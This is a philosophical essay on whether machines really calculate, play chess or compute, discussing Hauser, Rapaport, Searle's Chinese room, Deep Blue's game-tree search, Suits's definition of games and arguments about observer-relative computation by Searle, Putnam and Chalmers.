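Most people accept both premises separately but would deny the conclusion. Hauser (1993) thinks they should stop denying it. The usual way to avoid the conclusion is to say that "calculates" means one thing when applied to people and another when applied to Cal. Hauser considers whether consciousness, autonomy, intentionality or unity might make the difference. He rejects any standard that, applied consistently, would mean that people don't think either, or that we couldn't tell whether they do.

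One might object that Cal isn't really calculating because it isn't conscious. Hauser replies that nobody can observe whether anyone else is conscious, so if consciousness were our standard, we ought to seriously doubt whether other people think, which we don't doubt.

This shows at most that nobody checks for consciousness before saying that a cashier has added up a bill. Searle had already answered a similar point in 1980 by distinguishing how we know that other people have mental states from what we attribute to them. We can reasonably assume that the cashier is conscious because she behaves as we do and has a brain like ours. Cal produces the same totals, but we know how it does so, and its construction gives us no similar reason to think it is conscious.

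Another objection is that computers lack autonomy because they have no will of their own and do only what we tell them. Hauser says that if we know about our own freedom by introspection, we can't know that other people are free. If we don't know about it by introspection, it is hard to see how we know about it at all. The objector also has to show that some human acts are free in a way that no act of a computer could be.

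Rapaport adds that calculators sometimes do things their manuals don't mention. On many models you can raise a number to a power by entering it, pressing × and then pressing = repeatedly. In any case, freedom seems to have little to do with arithmetic, since a clerk who unwillingly adds a column of figures on her boss's orders still adds it.

Hauser takes the objection from intentionality more seriously. He thinks Searle's version may just repeat the objection from consciousness, because Searle says a computer's symbols mean something only to us but gives no public test for whether they mean anything to the computer. In his remark about Kurzweil, Searle says the calculator falls short because it lacks conscious thought, which supports Hauser's diagnosis.

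Dretske's version does offer a public test, causal connection with the world, but Hauser argues that this test is too strict even for words like "red" and "dog". Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, used many words for things she could neither see nor hear, and it would be absurd to say they meant nothing to her. The test suits numerals even less, since nobody can see or touch the number two. Perhaps a person who means two by "2" must be able to count pairs of things. But someone cut off from all outside sensation could still count her breaths, or the number of times she had carried a digit. If that is enough contact with the world, Hauser says, Cal has enough too, so long as it can count key presses or the repetitions of a loop.

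Rapaport objects that a pocket calculator can't count key presses, but his own trick with the = key suggests that some can. On many calculators, if you enter 0 + 1 and keep pressing =, the display shows 1, 2, 3 and so on. Rapaport prefers to say that Cal connects the numerals on its keys and display with data structures inside it, and the operation signs with operations it carries out. He thinks this gives Cal as much intentionality as adding requires.

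These replies don't fully answer Dretske. The police dog's brain state is reliably connected to marijuana, yet Dretske still refused to credit the dog with a belief. A display that keeps count of key presses is much like that brain state. To answer him, Hauser would have to add something like Beckermann's argument that it is a mistake to demand more than a reliable connection.

Finally, Hauser argues against the objection from unity, which holds that Cal doesn't calculate because it can't do anything else and a thinker needs many connected abilities. He imagines programming his laptop, Sparky, to emulate Cal using the same procedure. It would be odd to say that Sparky calculates and Cal doesn't just because Sparky can also do other things. Hauser quotes Dretske's own remark that we don't deny people the capacity to love because they can't do differential calculus.

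For Hauser, it is enough that he *could* follow Cal's procedure by hand and would be calculating if he did, even if people don't normally use that procedure.

Doing Cal's steps by hand may not be enough to count as calculating. Suppose someone follows Cal's rules for rows of 0s and 1s, believing they are a knitting pattern, and writes down the binary numeral for 42 without knowing that any numbers are involved. Anyone who thinks that following the procedure is enough will say that she has calculated, perhaps without knowing it. Searle and Dretske will say that she hasn't, for the same reason that the man in the Chinese room hasn't answered any questions in his own mind. Hauser's appeal to doing the steps by hand sounds convincing because we imagine Hauser doing them, and he knows what they are for.

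### Weak and strong thinking

Rapaport agrees that Cal calculates and sees no basis for denying it. He thinks the problem is the first premise, that calculating is thinking. A thing thinks in what he calls the minimal sense if it has at least one mental ability, and in the maximal sense if it has all or most of them, or roughly enough to pass Turing's test. Hauser's argument is sound but unexciting if thinking is meant in the minimal sense. In the maximal sense, calculating isn't thinking, because a machine could do arithmetic and fail Turing's test, or pass the test while being hopeless at arithmetic.

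Hauser replies that the weak conclusion is exciting enough, since Searle, Dretske and Descartes would all deny that Cal has even one mental ability. He also doubts that there are two senses. Lake Michigan contains much more water than a glass does, but "contains water" means the same in both cases. Rapaport says that thinking comes in degrees, with people near one end and calculators nearer the other, and a difference in degree isn't a difference in meaning. Hauser's cat can't add but certainly knows where her food bowl is, and a standard as high as Turing's test would exclude her too.

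Hauser is more convincing in this exchange about the word "thinks". But his argument also depends on calculating being a mental ability when Cal does it, and neither sense of "thinks" settles whether it is. "Calculating is thinking" sounds obvious because only people calculated until there were machines for it, and people think when they calculate. We can't assume that this generalization also covers the machines. Searle could therefore accept that Cal calculates and reject the first premise, which is what his sentence about the adding machine commits him to. He doesn't have to hold the view that Hauser attributes to him.

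Rapaport also asks how simple a calculator can be. MiniCal can add only 2 and 3. MicroCal, which he credits to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, is a piece of cardboard with "2 + 3 =" on one side and "5" on the other. NanoCal is a sheet of paper with "2 + 3 = 5" written on it. Rapaport suspects that the boundary falls between physical devices that execute programs and static things like texts and reference books. NanoCal, like the film of a calculator, depicts a sum without performing any step of it.

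A parable by the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, on the website Read the Sequences, describes a harder case. In an imaginary world, experts have typed a giant table of sums into every pocket calculator, covering all numbers from zero to one hundred, and many philosophers there say that the calculators only simulate addition. The calculators respond to their keys, so they aren't depictions, but they look up every answer and never carry a digit. Most adults also recall 7 + 6 from memory, so it would be hasty to side with the philosophers. Unlike the table, though, adults can also work out sums that nobody has stored.

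### Gears and the laws of physics

In Hofstadter's dialogue, Sandy answers Pat's doubt about the cash register with a passage adapted from Dennett's *Brainstorms*, which used a computer as its example: "Cash registers can't really calculate; they can only spin their gears." But they can't really spin their gears either, the passage continues, because they can only follow the laws of physics. By the same reasoning, Sandy says, people can't really calculate because they only manipulate mental symbols. They don't really manipulate symbols either, because they only fire neurons, and the neurons only obey the laws of physics. This reasoning would imply that neither calculation nor hurricanes exist.

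Describing what a machine does in lower-level terms doesn't by itself show that the machine isn't calculating, because everything that happens can be described in terms of physics. Someone who says only that computers "just push symbols around" has given no reason to think that they don't also calculate.

Searle and Dretske also say that symbols mean something to people but not to a cash register, and the regress doesn't address that claim. It also doesn't show that cash registers calculate. A music box spins its gears and obeys the laws of physics, but it plays a tune without adding anything up. Since "it only spins its gears" is a fair description of some machines, Sandy needs to explain why it isn't a fair description of the cash register.

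Sandy does have a point about what "calculate" means. Sandy agrees that a cash register doesn't feel what a schoolchild feels when doing sums. But if that feeling were part of calculating, only a very complicated program could calculate, and it would presumably get careless, make mistakes and doodle in the margin. Few people think a calculator would do more genuine arithmetic if it sometimes got the answer wrong.

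### What "calculate" has to mean

To say why the cash register adds and the music box doesn't, the critics need a definition. The philosopher Robert Cummins gives one in *Interpretational Semantics*, a chapter of his book *Meaning and Mental Representation*. Numbers can't be states of a machine, but numerals can. Let g be the function that takes each sequence of key presses x to the display y that it causes, and let I be an interpretation that assigns numbers to key presses and displays. The machine adds if there is an interpretation on which

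g(x) = y if and only if +(I(x)) = I(y).

If x is the sequence for 27 + 15, then I(x) is the pair of numbers 27 and 15, the plus function maps that pair to 42, and the display y must be one that I maps to 42. Standard adding machines also *compute* g, which means that they get from x to y by executing the steps of a program, whereas planets stay in their orbits without executing one.

Cummins says that in one sense a calculator adds because it represents numbers, but in a more important sense it represents numbers because it adds. Suppose the factory crosses some wires and the display shows the wrong digits. We would call the display scrambled, which makes sense only if its states have a meaning in the machine apart from what the digits conventionally mean to us. We could find that meaning by working out which reading of the display makes the sums correct. Cummins thinks this kind of representation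 is very different from intentionality, the aboutness of thoughts.

On a definition like his, a calculator calculates, and calculating requires no understanding. That gives Searle's critics their example, but Hauser still needs separate support for his first premise. The definition is also permissive because, as Egan remarks in *How to Think about Mental Content*, "mappings are cheap". For instance, a machine that multiplies positive numbers also adds if we read each numeral as standing for the logarithm of its usual value, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The critics must either accept that or say which interpretations count.

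Dretske needs "calculate" to mean something like working out a result with numerals that mean numbers to whoever is using them. This keeps calculating a mental activity, as tradition has it, but the consequences are hard to accept. It implies that no bank's computer has ever calculated interest. It also puts in doubt whether a child who has learned to carry the 1 by rote, with no idea why, is calculating.

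Dretske would also need another word for what calculators do, and the storm analogy would fail for that activity. A laptop that simulates a storm produces no rain, but a laptop that emulates a calculator does what the calculator does, getting the same answers by the same steps.

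## Does a chess computer really play chess?

Searle's critics also use chess as an example, but it raises a difficulty that arithmetic doesn't, because a chess player takes part in a contest with an opponent, while a calculator only has to produce a number. A person who agrees that calculators calculate might still doubt that a machine can take part in anything. Much of the argument concerns Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in New York in 1997.

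### How Deep Blue chose its moves

Deep Blue won the sixth and last game on May 11, taking the match with two wins, one loss and three draws, according to the Washington Examiner's *Be Afraid* (1997). Searle explained how the machine worked in "I Married a Computer", an essay of April 1999 in The New York Review of Books. It used game-tree search. From the position on the board, the program generated a branching tree of its possible moves, the opponent's replies to each, and its answers to those replies. At some depth it stopped and scored each final position. Losing its queen lowered the score and taking the opponent's queen raised it. The placing of the pawns and the number of moves open to each piece also counted, and IBM claimed to use about 8,000 factors.

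The program then chose a move by working backward from the scores. Suppose it looks ahead only one move of its own and one reply. Move A allows replies that lead to positions worth 3 or 5 to the machine, and move B allows replies worth 2 or 9. The program assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worse for the machine, so A is worth min(3, 5) = 3 and B is worth min(2, 9) = 2. It takes the larger of these, max(3, 2) = 3, and plays A. The machine could get the 9 only if its opponent blundered. In a deeper tree, the program repeats this calculation level by level, taking the lowest value on the opponent's turns and the highest on its own.

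Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, puts Kasparov's rate at two. Even so, Deep Blue could not examine every line of play. A typical position offers about 35 moves, so a full search to twelve levels, the depth the press reported, would involve 35¹², or about 3.4 × 10¹⁸, final positions and take Deep Blue more than 500 years.

Chess programs therefore skip most of the tree. In the small example, once the program has calculated that A is worth 3, it can abandon B as soon as it finds the reply worth 2. The opponent can limit B to 2 whatever the other reply is worth, so the program doesn't need to evaluate the reply worth 9. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, doesn't change the value of the move the program chooses, and it saves the most work when the program examines the best moves first. With perfect ordering, the twelve-level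 search would need only about 3.7 billion final positions, which Deep Blue could evaluate in about 18 seconds.

A chess program has to search because it doesn't already know the best moves, and knowledge of chess helps it guess which they are. In *Into the Deep Blue Yonder* (1997), the philosopher Tim van Gelder gives the example of a rule of thumb for finding checkmates, which is to look first at moves that leave the opponent the fewest replies. He argues that people who call Deep Blue a stupid number cruncher forget how much human knowledge of this kind its team, which included a grandmaster, built into it.

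### Searle's chess room

Searle thought the public had misunderstood the match by supposing that much the same thing was going on inside Deep Blue as inside Kasparov. Kasparov was conscious of the board and studied it to work out his next move. He also thought about his broader strategy, and no doubt had stray thoughts about earlier matches and what defeat would mean. "Kasparov was, quite literally, playing chess," Searle wrote, and nothing remotely like this happened inside Deep Blue. The machine shuffled symbols that its programmers used to represent pieces and moves, but the symbols meant nothing to it.

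Deep Blue didn't play chess if playing requires doing everything Kasparov did, but players can do without some of those things. Stray thoughts about earlier matches are optional. Studying the position is also optional for a while, since a grandmaster may make the first ten moves of a familiar opening from memory and is still playing chess during those moves. Searle doesn't say which of the things Kasparov did are essential.

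Searle offered a new version of the Chinese room in reply to anyone who thinks that the computer understands chess. The man in the room knows no chess, and he doesn't know that the symbols coming in and going out stand for positions and moves. If the rulebook is good enough, people outside will say that he is a good player who understands chess. They will be wrong, and Searle concludes that no other computer understands chess solely by running the program either.

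That conclusion is about understanding, and it doesn't follow that the man, or the computer, isn't playing. Searle writes that the man "will win chess games", and it is hard to see how anyone could win one, other than by default, without someone or something playing it on his side.

The match between Kasparov and Deep Blue raises the same difficulty. Chess takes two players, so if Kasparov was literally playing, someone or something was playing against him. Searle answers that the real competition was between Kasparov and a team of engineers and programmers. This resembles Dretske's view that people add by using calculators, and it has a similar weakness. The engineers designed the search and the scoring, but they didn't choose the moves, and during a game they had to wait to find out what the machine would do. Similarly, a trainer who has taught a pupil everything she knows isn't the one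 playing the pupil's games. Searle could reply that the pupil, unlike Deep Blue, understands the game, but he would then be relying again on the claim that playing requires understanding, and the engineers' role would no longer matter to his argument.

Searle compares Deep Blue to a steel robot that could carry a football and that no human could tackle. He thinks we would learn nothing about human football from such a robot, and that we learn nothing about human chess from Deep Blue. He may be right. But a league that banned the robot would probably complain that it had an unfair advantage, and would therefore be treating it as a player.

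### Turing's paper machine

Turing's chess program of 1948 already used much the same arrangement as Searle's chess room. He wrote it for what he called a paper machine, a set of simple instructions in ordinary English that a person carries out by hand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the operator need not know that a game is going on, and a string such as "N–QB7", which a chess player would read as a knight move, may mean nothing to him. Turing had written similar instructions during the Second World War for human "computers" who worked on German ciphers without needing to know what their calculations were for.

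Suppose the operator passes his slips of paper under the door to someone who makes the moves on a board and replies with her own. After forty moves she is checkmated, so she has certainly played a game of chess. The operator doesn't seem to have played in the ordinary sense, and if she congratulated him he wouldn't know what she meant. But one can say that the operator, the instructions and the paper together played against her.

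This is the systems reply again, but it is easier to accept here than in the Chinese room. Anyone who says that the whole room understands Chinese has to credit it with an understanding that the only person in it lacks. The claim that the whole room plays chess can rest on its observable moves, which respond to the opponent's. That won't satisfy someone who thinks that playing requires understanding.

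The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999* (1999) that Searle was looking for the understanding in the wrong place. A person following rules by hand might need 50,000 years and billions of notes to produce one second of intelligent conversation. On his account, that person would be a small part of a larger system, and any understanding would lie in the changing symbols on the paper. Chess is less demanding, but a clerk who spent one minute on each position would still need about 380 years to do what Deep Blue did in a second. By then the clerk would have forgotten the early positions, and the next move would depend on what was in the notes. This makes it natural to look beyond the clerk for the chess player, but it doesn't establish Moravec's larger claim that the notes contain understanding.

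### Kurzweil's artificial stomach

In his essay, a review of Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Searle accused Kurzweil of confusing simulation with duplication. Kurzweil replied in *The New York Review of Books* that he had been writing about a third category, "functionally equivalent re-creation". Searle had pointed out that nobody could digest a pizza by stuffing it into a computer simulating a stomach. Kurzweil answered that a properly designed artificial stomach could digest it, and that he had in mind the same kind of re-creation of the brain.

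Searle replied that Kurzweil's phrase "functionally equivalent" is ambiguous because it doesn't specify what the system functions to do. A machine might function to behave as if it were conscious, which would be simulation, or to cause actual conscious states, which would be duplication. He thought the phrase only disguised this distinction "for one step".

The two men also disagreed about what Kurzweil had said about Deep Blue. Kurzweil denied citing it as evidence of superior machine intelligence and said he had used it to contrast human and machine approaches to chess. Searle then quoted a passage from the book suggesting that Deep Blue had been thinking through the moves while Kasparov hadn't had time to think much. The passage begins "One could say", so it is unclear how firmly Kurzweil meant it.

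Searle is right that the phrase is incomplete until we say what the function is, but for chess we can say. If the function is to choose moves that win games against strong opponents, Deep Blue was at least Kasparov's equal over those six games. If it is to study a position consciously, nothing about the match suggests that Deep Blue did so. An artificial stomach digests because it breaks down real food, whereas the simulated one leaves the pizza as it was. Deep Blue is like the artificial stomach in that its moves changed the actual position Kasparov faced. It needed a person to move the pieces, but people also play by post or by calling out their moves.

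### Perfect play from a table

Searle's man looks things up in a book, and for a few chess endings he would need only a book of answers. The computer scientists Maarten van Emden and Vellino describe several such cases in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*. In 1977, M. R. B. Clarke reported that he had built a table for the ending of king and pawn against king. Its 98,304 entries each paired a position with a best move, which allowed a program to play the ending perfectly. Kenneth Thompson of Bell Labs made a table of about 4 million entries for the harder ending of king and queen against king and rook. At 400 entries a page, it would fill 10,000 pages.

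The side with the queen can force a win from nearly every starting position in this ending, and chess masters can usually do it against any human opponent. At a conference in Toronto in 1977, two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, repeatedly failed to do it against Thompson's table. They asked what ideas lay behind the defense, but Thompson didn't know and couldn't find out from the program, because the table didn't record the reasons for its moves.

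So someone who knew no chess but could find an entry in a telephone directory could have frustrated two masters. Van Emden and Vellino agree with Searle that no thought takes place when a program looks up its moves like this. It follows that good moves alone don't tell us that whoever or whatever is making them is thinking. (Thompson's computer had earlier worked through every position in the ending in order to fill the table, but during the game the program only retrieved the results.)

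Nobody could play a whole game of chess by looking up each move in a table. Van Emden and Vellino cite an estimate of 10⁵⁰ legal positions. At ten bytes per entry, a complete table would take up about 10⁴² gigabytes. (Their paper gives 10³⁹, apparently a slip.) For most of a game, then, a program has to work out its move from the current position. The opposite extreme is a very short program that contains only the rules and searches every line to the end. It needs hardly any memory but far too much time.

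Between these extremes, van Emden and Vellino place programs that use fewer resources because they group positions together. One kind recognizes a type of position and plays the move that suits it. Another recognizes a type of position and picks a smaller goal, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board, then searches for a way to reach it. A person can follow what these programs are doing, which is impossible with the table. Van Emden and Vellino don't claim that the programs think, but they deny that the programs are no different from the table as far as thinking is concerned.

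Deep Blue and a program that uses Thompson's table both follow rules, but their procedures are very different. The program with the table copies out a stored answer, while Deep Blue compares the consequences of millions of possible moves. The Chinese room is often pictured as a giant phrase book, and this difference corrects that picture. It doesn't refute Searle, because his rulebook could contain any program. He would say that a man could carry out Deep Blue's search by hand, given enough time, and understand no more chess than if he had used Thompson's table.

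### What is the machine simulating?

A chess program might simulate a legal game, a strong player or a human player's thinking, and whether it really does what it simulates has a different answer in each case.

A legal game of chess is a series of moves, each permitted by the rules in the position left by the previous move. Deep Blue and Kasparov produced six such games, which were complete even though one side's moves came from a computer. As van Gelder points out, chess is a self-contained formal system in which the rules define every position and move exactly, and nothing off the board matters. A knight can be a piece of wood or a symbol in a computer's memory. By contrast, the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* only depicts a game when the spaceship's computer, HAL, beats an astronaut at chess. The filmmakers copied the moves from an old game played in Hamburg, and if the actor had moved a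 different piece, nothing on the set would have worked out a reply.

A strong player regularly gets good results against good opponents. If a program keeps beating grandmasters under ordinary tournament conditions, it makes little sense to say that it only simulates playing strength, because its opponents have really lost. This definition covers only results, not how the player chooses its moves, so a lookup table could be a strong player of one endgame.

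Searle had in mind a human player's thinking, which Deep Blue didn't carry out. The program hardly even simulated that thinking, since it followed steps that no human player could follow. Kasparov noticed the difference in an earlier game against the machine, which he described in Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*. Deep Blue gave up a pawn for no immediate return. Computers usually avoid giving up pieces, so the move astonished him, and he felt that he was facing a new kind of intelligence. He later learned that the machine had calculated every possibility through to winning the pawn back six moves later. A human might have played the same move based on a feeling about the position. Van Gelder maintains that Deep Blue was also thinking about its moves, but he accepts that its thought processes differed significantly from Kasparov's.

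Deep Blue poses a small problem for Searle's critics, who offer chess as a case in which a simulation is also the real thing. If it played real games, and played them well, without simulating Kasparov's thinking, one might say that it was not a simulation of anything. It would then be a machine that plays chess, just as a crane is a machine that lifts, and would be no exception to the rule that simulations are never what they simulate.

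Suppose a modern computer emulates Deep Blue, chip by chip, and plays against a grandmaster. The emulation is a simulation, since its states track those of the original machine. It also chooses the same moves for the same reasons, in the sense that it computes the same scores and makes the same comparisons. If Deep Blue played chess, so does its emulation. Similarly, a program written to predict a particular club player's moves, mistakes included, could be entered in a tournament, where it would simulate her choices while making moves in real games.

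### Are the rules enough?

The argument so far has assumed that choosing and making legal moves against an opponent is enough to count as playing chess. Searle's own account of chess, in his philosophy of language, seems at first to support this. In the 1960s he distinguished rules that regulate what people would do anyway, as table manners regulate eating, from constitutive rules, which create the activity they govern. Without the rules of chess, people could still push carved pieces around a board, but nobody could castle or give checkmate. *Can Constitutive Rules Create a Practice?* starts from Searle's 1969 statement that acting in accordance with the rules constitutes playing chess.

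Taken at face value, that sentence favors the machine: Deep Blue's moves accorded with the rules, so Deep Blue played. But in 2010 Searle wrote, more cautiously, that acting in accordance with enough of the rules is a *necessary* condition of playing chess, which leaves room for other conditions. He could also argue that computers fail this condition, because something without agency doesn't act at all. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, quotes him as writing that superintelligent computers would have, literally speaking, "no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency".

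*Can Constitutive Rules Create a Practice?* argues on independent grounds that the rules make a new form of behavior possible but can't by themselves bring a practice into existence. People also have to take the rules up, arrange games and accept the results. In the 1997 match, the people around the machine did all of this. In his 1999 essay, Searle listed football games, money and marriage among the things that require conscious agents to exist. That is probably true of football and chess as institutions, but it doesn't follow that every participant in every game must be conscious.

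*Constitutive Rules and Agency* adds a condition on the individual player. On this account, the rules of chess define a pattern of activity that someone could produce without meaning to, and a person follows the rules only by producing it intentionally. Two toddlers pushing the pieces around might happen to make three legal moves each, but they wouldn't be playing chess, even though a record of their moves would look like the start of a game.

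Deep Blue doesn't fit well on either side of this contrast. Its moves were legal because the program contained the rules and used them to generate its options. If the programmers had changed the rule for knights, its knights would have moved differently. But nobody has shown that it *intended* to follow the rules. The toddlers' moves have no connection to the rules at all, so their case shows that playing requires some connection, but not that the connection has to be an intention. Anyone who wants to exclude the machine needs an example in which the rules reliably govern the moves and we still refuse to call it playing. The man in the chess room is the obvious candidate, but people who think the room as a whole is playing won't accept it.

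### Suits and the spirit of the game

Bernard Suits, a philosopher who wrote about games, asked for more than obedience to rules. His short definition of playing a game is the "voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Reiland, in *Squid Games and the Lusory Attitude*, sets out the full version, which has three parts:

1. The player tries to bring about a certain state of affairs.
2. The player uses only means that the rules permit, and the rules forbid more efficient means in favor of less efficient ones.
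3. The player accepts the rules just because they make the activity possible. Suits calls this the lusory attitude, from the Latin word for play.

In chess, the state of affairs is roughly an arrangement of pieces in which the enemy king can't escape. The efficient way to produce it would be to pick up the pieces and put them there. A chess player instead takes turns, moves bishops only diagonally, and puts up with an opponent who is trying to trap her king. She accepts these restrictions because they make the game possible.

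Deep Blue perhaps meets the first two of Suits's conditions. Its search favored moves that led toward checkmate, and it used only permitted means. But it didn't accept the rules for the sake of the game, or for any other reason. Its program generated only legal moves, so it never had to decide against putting a bishop on the wrong square. Giving it a robot arm that could knock over Kasparov's king wouldn't change this if the program simply never used the arm that way. So Deep Blue didn't play a game by Suits's definition, which Searle could have cited in his support.

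Suits's definition may be too strict. Imagine a boy whose father enters him in a chess tournament against his will. The boy dislikes chess and follows the rules only because his father would be furious if he were disqualified. He loses in thirty moves. Most people would say that he played badly, and would find it odd to say that he hadn't played. A defender of Suits could reply that the boy accepts the rules in order to have the game, and wants the game only to keep the peace at home. Separating these two reasons saves the definition. But the definition still requires a player to accept the rules in some sense, and we have no grounds to say that Deep Blue does.

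If we adopt Suits's definition, neither Deep Blue nor an emulation of it plays chess, and for the same reason. The emulation lacks nothing that the original machine had, whereas a simulated storm lacks the original's water. The comparison with Kasparov is less favorable to Searle's critics. Kasparov accepted the rules of chess, and a program that reproduced only his moves would leave that out. A simulation that reproduced everything in his brain might accept the rules as he did, but we couldn't tell from its moves.

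## Is a machine computing only because someone interprets it that way?

When Searle attacked strong AI in 1980, he assumed that a computer manipulates symbols by their form and denied only that the symbols mean anything to it. From 1990 he argued that nothing computes except in relation to people who treat it as computing. He called such features observer-relative. Money is another example, since a banknote is worth something only because people accept it as payment.

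Searle's most radical answer to the chess reply is that a machine computes only because someone interprets it that way. His critics say that an emulated calculator really calculates because it does what the original does. But if computing is observer-relative, the original wasn't calculating by itself either. Voltages change in both machines, and neither calculates until people treat the voltages as numerals. Similarly, Deep Blue would have played chess only relative to people who took its output as moves. The supposed counterexample to the storm analogy would then depend on observers, whereas rain is wet whether or not anyone interprets it.

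### A wall that runs WordStar

Searle argued in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* that a machine computes only because someone interprets it that way. Turing described computation in terms of 0s and 1s, but anyone who opens a computer finds only voltages, which engineers have agreed to count as 0s and 1s. Cogs or water pipes would do as well, and one cognitive scientist had suggested trained pigeons. Defenders of computational theories of mind saw no problem with this, since manufacturers can also make carburetors from brass or steel. Searle thought the comparison was misleading because a carburetor has to produce a particular physical effect, which limits what it can be made from, while a computer needs only parts that someone can label as 0s and 1s.

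If labels are enough to make something a computer, anything is a computer under some description. Searle's example was the wall behind him. He said some pattern in the movements of its molecules matches the structure of WordStar, an early word-processing program, so the wall is running WordStar. A big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs.

The wall is the best-known part of the argument, but Searle didn't think much depended on it. He expected that a stricter definition of computation, perhaps one that required the right causal relations between a program's states, could exclude walls, but an outside observer would still have to supply the labels. He compared computers with chairs. We might find objects in nature that are shaped like chairs, but none functions as a chair until someone uses or regards it as one. Similarly, we might find a pattern in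 the brain that matches a program, but to say that the brain is *computing* is also to say that someone has interpreted the pattern.

Searle also considered a machine that multiplies 6 by 8. It might do this by repeated addition, which it carries out in binary, using circuits that only change 0s to 1s and back. According to Searle, his opponents cheerfully admit that the multiplying is in the eye of the beholder, but they insist that the 0s and 1s are really there. He replied that the 0s and 1s need a beholder just as much. With a computer from a shop, the user is the beholder. The brain has no user, so Searle concluded that the question whether it is a digital computer has no clear sense. (In a letter to The New York Review of Books, he was more cautious and said only that nobody had yet given it one.)

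Searle thinks a person, unlike a calculator, can calculate without anyone interpreting her as calculating. Someone who does long division on paper is consciously following rules, and Searle says that her following them explains what she writes. On his view, a machine doing the same division only behaves *as if* it were following rules.

### Reading Chinese as chess

Searle had made a related point about meaning in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (*Scientific American*, January 1990). He imagines that the man in the Chinese room gets bored with shuffling meaningless symbols and decides to read them as moves in a chess game. An onlooker at the window decides that they are stock-market predictions. Searle asks whether the system now has a Chinese meaning, a chess meaning or both. He says there is no limit to how people can interpret the symbols, because the symbols have no meaning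 of their own.

In *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article*, a draft reply, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1989) said that Searle had accidentally made a testable claim and that it was false. If any text could bear any meaning, coded messages would often have several solutions. In the simplest kind of cipher, which replaces each letter with another throughout, an English message of more than about 20 letters generally has only one solution. McCarthy guessed that a Chinese message would need a few hundred characters at most to have only one.

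Suppose the onlooker decides that the Chinese character for "dog" means IBM. She then has to give the other characters in the sentence meanings that make it a sensible stock-market prediction. She may manage this once, but "dog" must mean IBM the next time it appears too, and she has already fixed the meanings of many of the characters around it. Before long she will run out of options. She could keep her interpretation by inventing more and more complicated rules, but the rules would end up about as long as the text. McCarthy challenged Searle to take a page of conversation from a Chinese novel and devise a language in which it was a stock-market prediction.

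McCarthy applied the same reasoning to the inside of a machine. Suppose a scientist examines the memory of a program that converses in Chinese and works out which states stand for which beliefs and goals. Suppose also that most of the program's behavior then makes sense as an attempt to reach those goals. McCarthy thought a very different interpretation of the states was about as likely to work as all the air in a room collecting at one end. He considered it optional to say that the program "really has" the beliefs, but added that we have no better basis for attributing beliefs to each other.

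McCarthy is right that Searle's "no limit" is a great exaggeration, at least for readings that anyone could state briefly. But even if a text has only one workable reading, it can mean nothing to whatever contains it. A coded message in a drawer has one solution, but the drawer doesn't understand it. Searle could drop the example of the bored man's chess game and still say that the symbols mean nothing to the man or the room.

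McCarthy's argument is strongest for material like Chinese conversation, which is irregular and full of repetition. Arithmetic and logic are much more symmetrical, and they sometimes allow a second reading that is as simple as the first and always works. For example, a multiplying machine adds if we take "2" to stand for the logarithm of 2, "3" for the logarithm of 3, and so on. The parts from which engineers build computers also allow such a second reading.

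### One gate, two functions

A logic gate is a circuit that takes two inputs and gives one output. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. The philosopher Ned Block, in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, describes a gate whose wires are at either 4 or 7 volts. It outputs 4 volts if both inputs are at 4 volts, and 7 volts otherwise.

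| Inputs (volts) | Output (volts) | Counting 4 volts as 1 and 7 volts as 0 | Counting 4 volts as 0 and 7 volts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 1 and 1 give 1 | 0 and 0 give 0 |
| 4 and 7 | 7 | 1 and 0 give 0 | 0 and 1 give 1 |
| 7 and 4 | 7 | 0 and 1 give 0 | 1 and 0 give 1 |
| 7 and 7 | 7 | 0 and 0 give 0 | 1 and 1 give 1 |
| **Function** | | **AND** | **OR** |

Nothing about the circuit makes one labeling more correct than the other. An engineer can use the same gate as an AND gate in one machine and an OR gate in another.

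But relabeling doesn't change the voltages in the first two columns, or what the gate would have done with other inputs. One row of the table always has a different output from the other three, even if we label each of the three wires separately. An exclusive-OR gate, which outputs 1 when its inputs differ, outputs 1 in two rows and 0 in the other two, so no labeling can turn Block's gate into one.

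The ambiguity carries over to larger circuits. Block describes a simple adder that sends two binary digits to an AND gate, which supplies the carry, and an exclusive-OR gate, which supplies the units digit. With the usual labels, it turns 0 and 0 into 0, 0 and 1 into 1, and 1 and 1 into 2 (in binary, 10). If we swap the labels 0 and 1 on every wire, the same circuit turns 0 and 0 into 1, 0 and 1 into 2, and 1 and 1 into 3, so it computes x + y + 1. The same is true of longer binary adders. Under the swapped labels, the voltages for 27 and 15 produce the voltages for 43.

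### What a wall lacks

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988, in more detail than Searle, that ordinary objects run programs. His simplest example is a program that only switches back and forth between two states, A and B. A rock is never in exactly the same physical condition twice, so we can watch one for seven minutes and call its condition A during the odd-numbered minutes and B during the even-numbered ones. The rock then goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, as the program requires.

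Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, objects that these labels fit only what happened to the rock in those seven minutes. A system that implements the program must go from A to B reliably, and would still have done so if the sun had come out or a truck had driven past. If the program also has rules for states C and D, the system must be one that would have followed them had it entered those states, even if it never does. Putnam's labels give us no reason to think the rock meets either requirement.

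Chalmers then found these requirements too easy to meet. A rock containing a reliable clock and a dial with enough settings would satisfy them for every program that takes no input, because such a program can only run through fixed sequences of states. He therefore turned to programs whose states have many separate parts, each of which can vary independently and affect the others. Few physical systems have the causal structure to implement a complex program of this kind, and a wall almost certainly lacks the structure for WordStar.

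Chalmers's definition still has a loophole. It would count certain systems as computing because they keep a record of everything that has happened to every part, although they lack the right sort of structure. But even with three parts, such a system would triple in size at every step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. Chalmers admits that a finished account would exclude these systems too.

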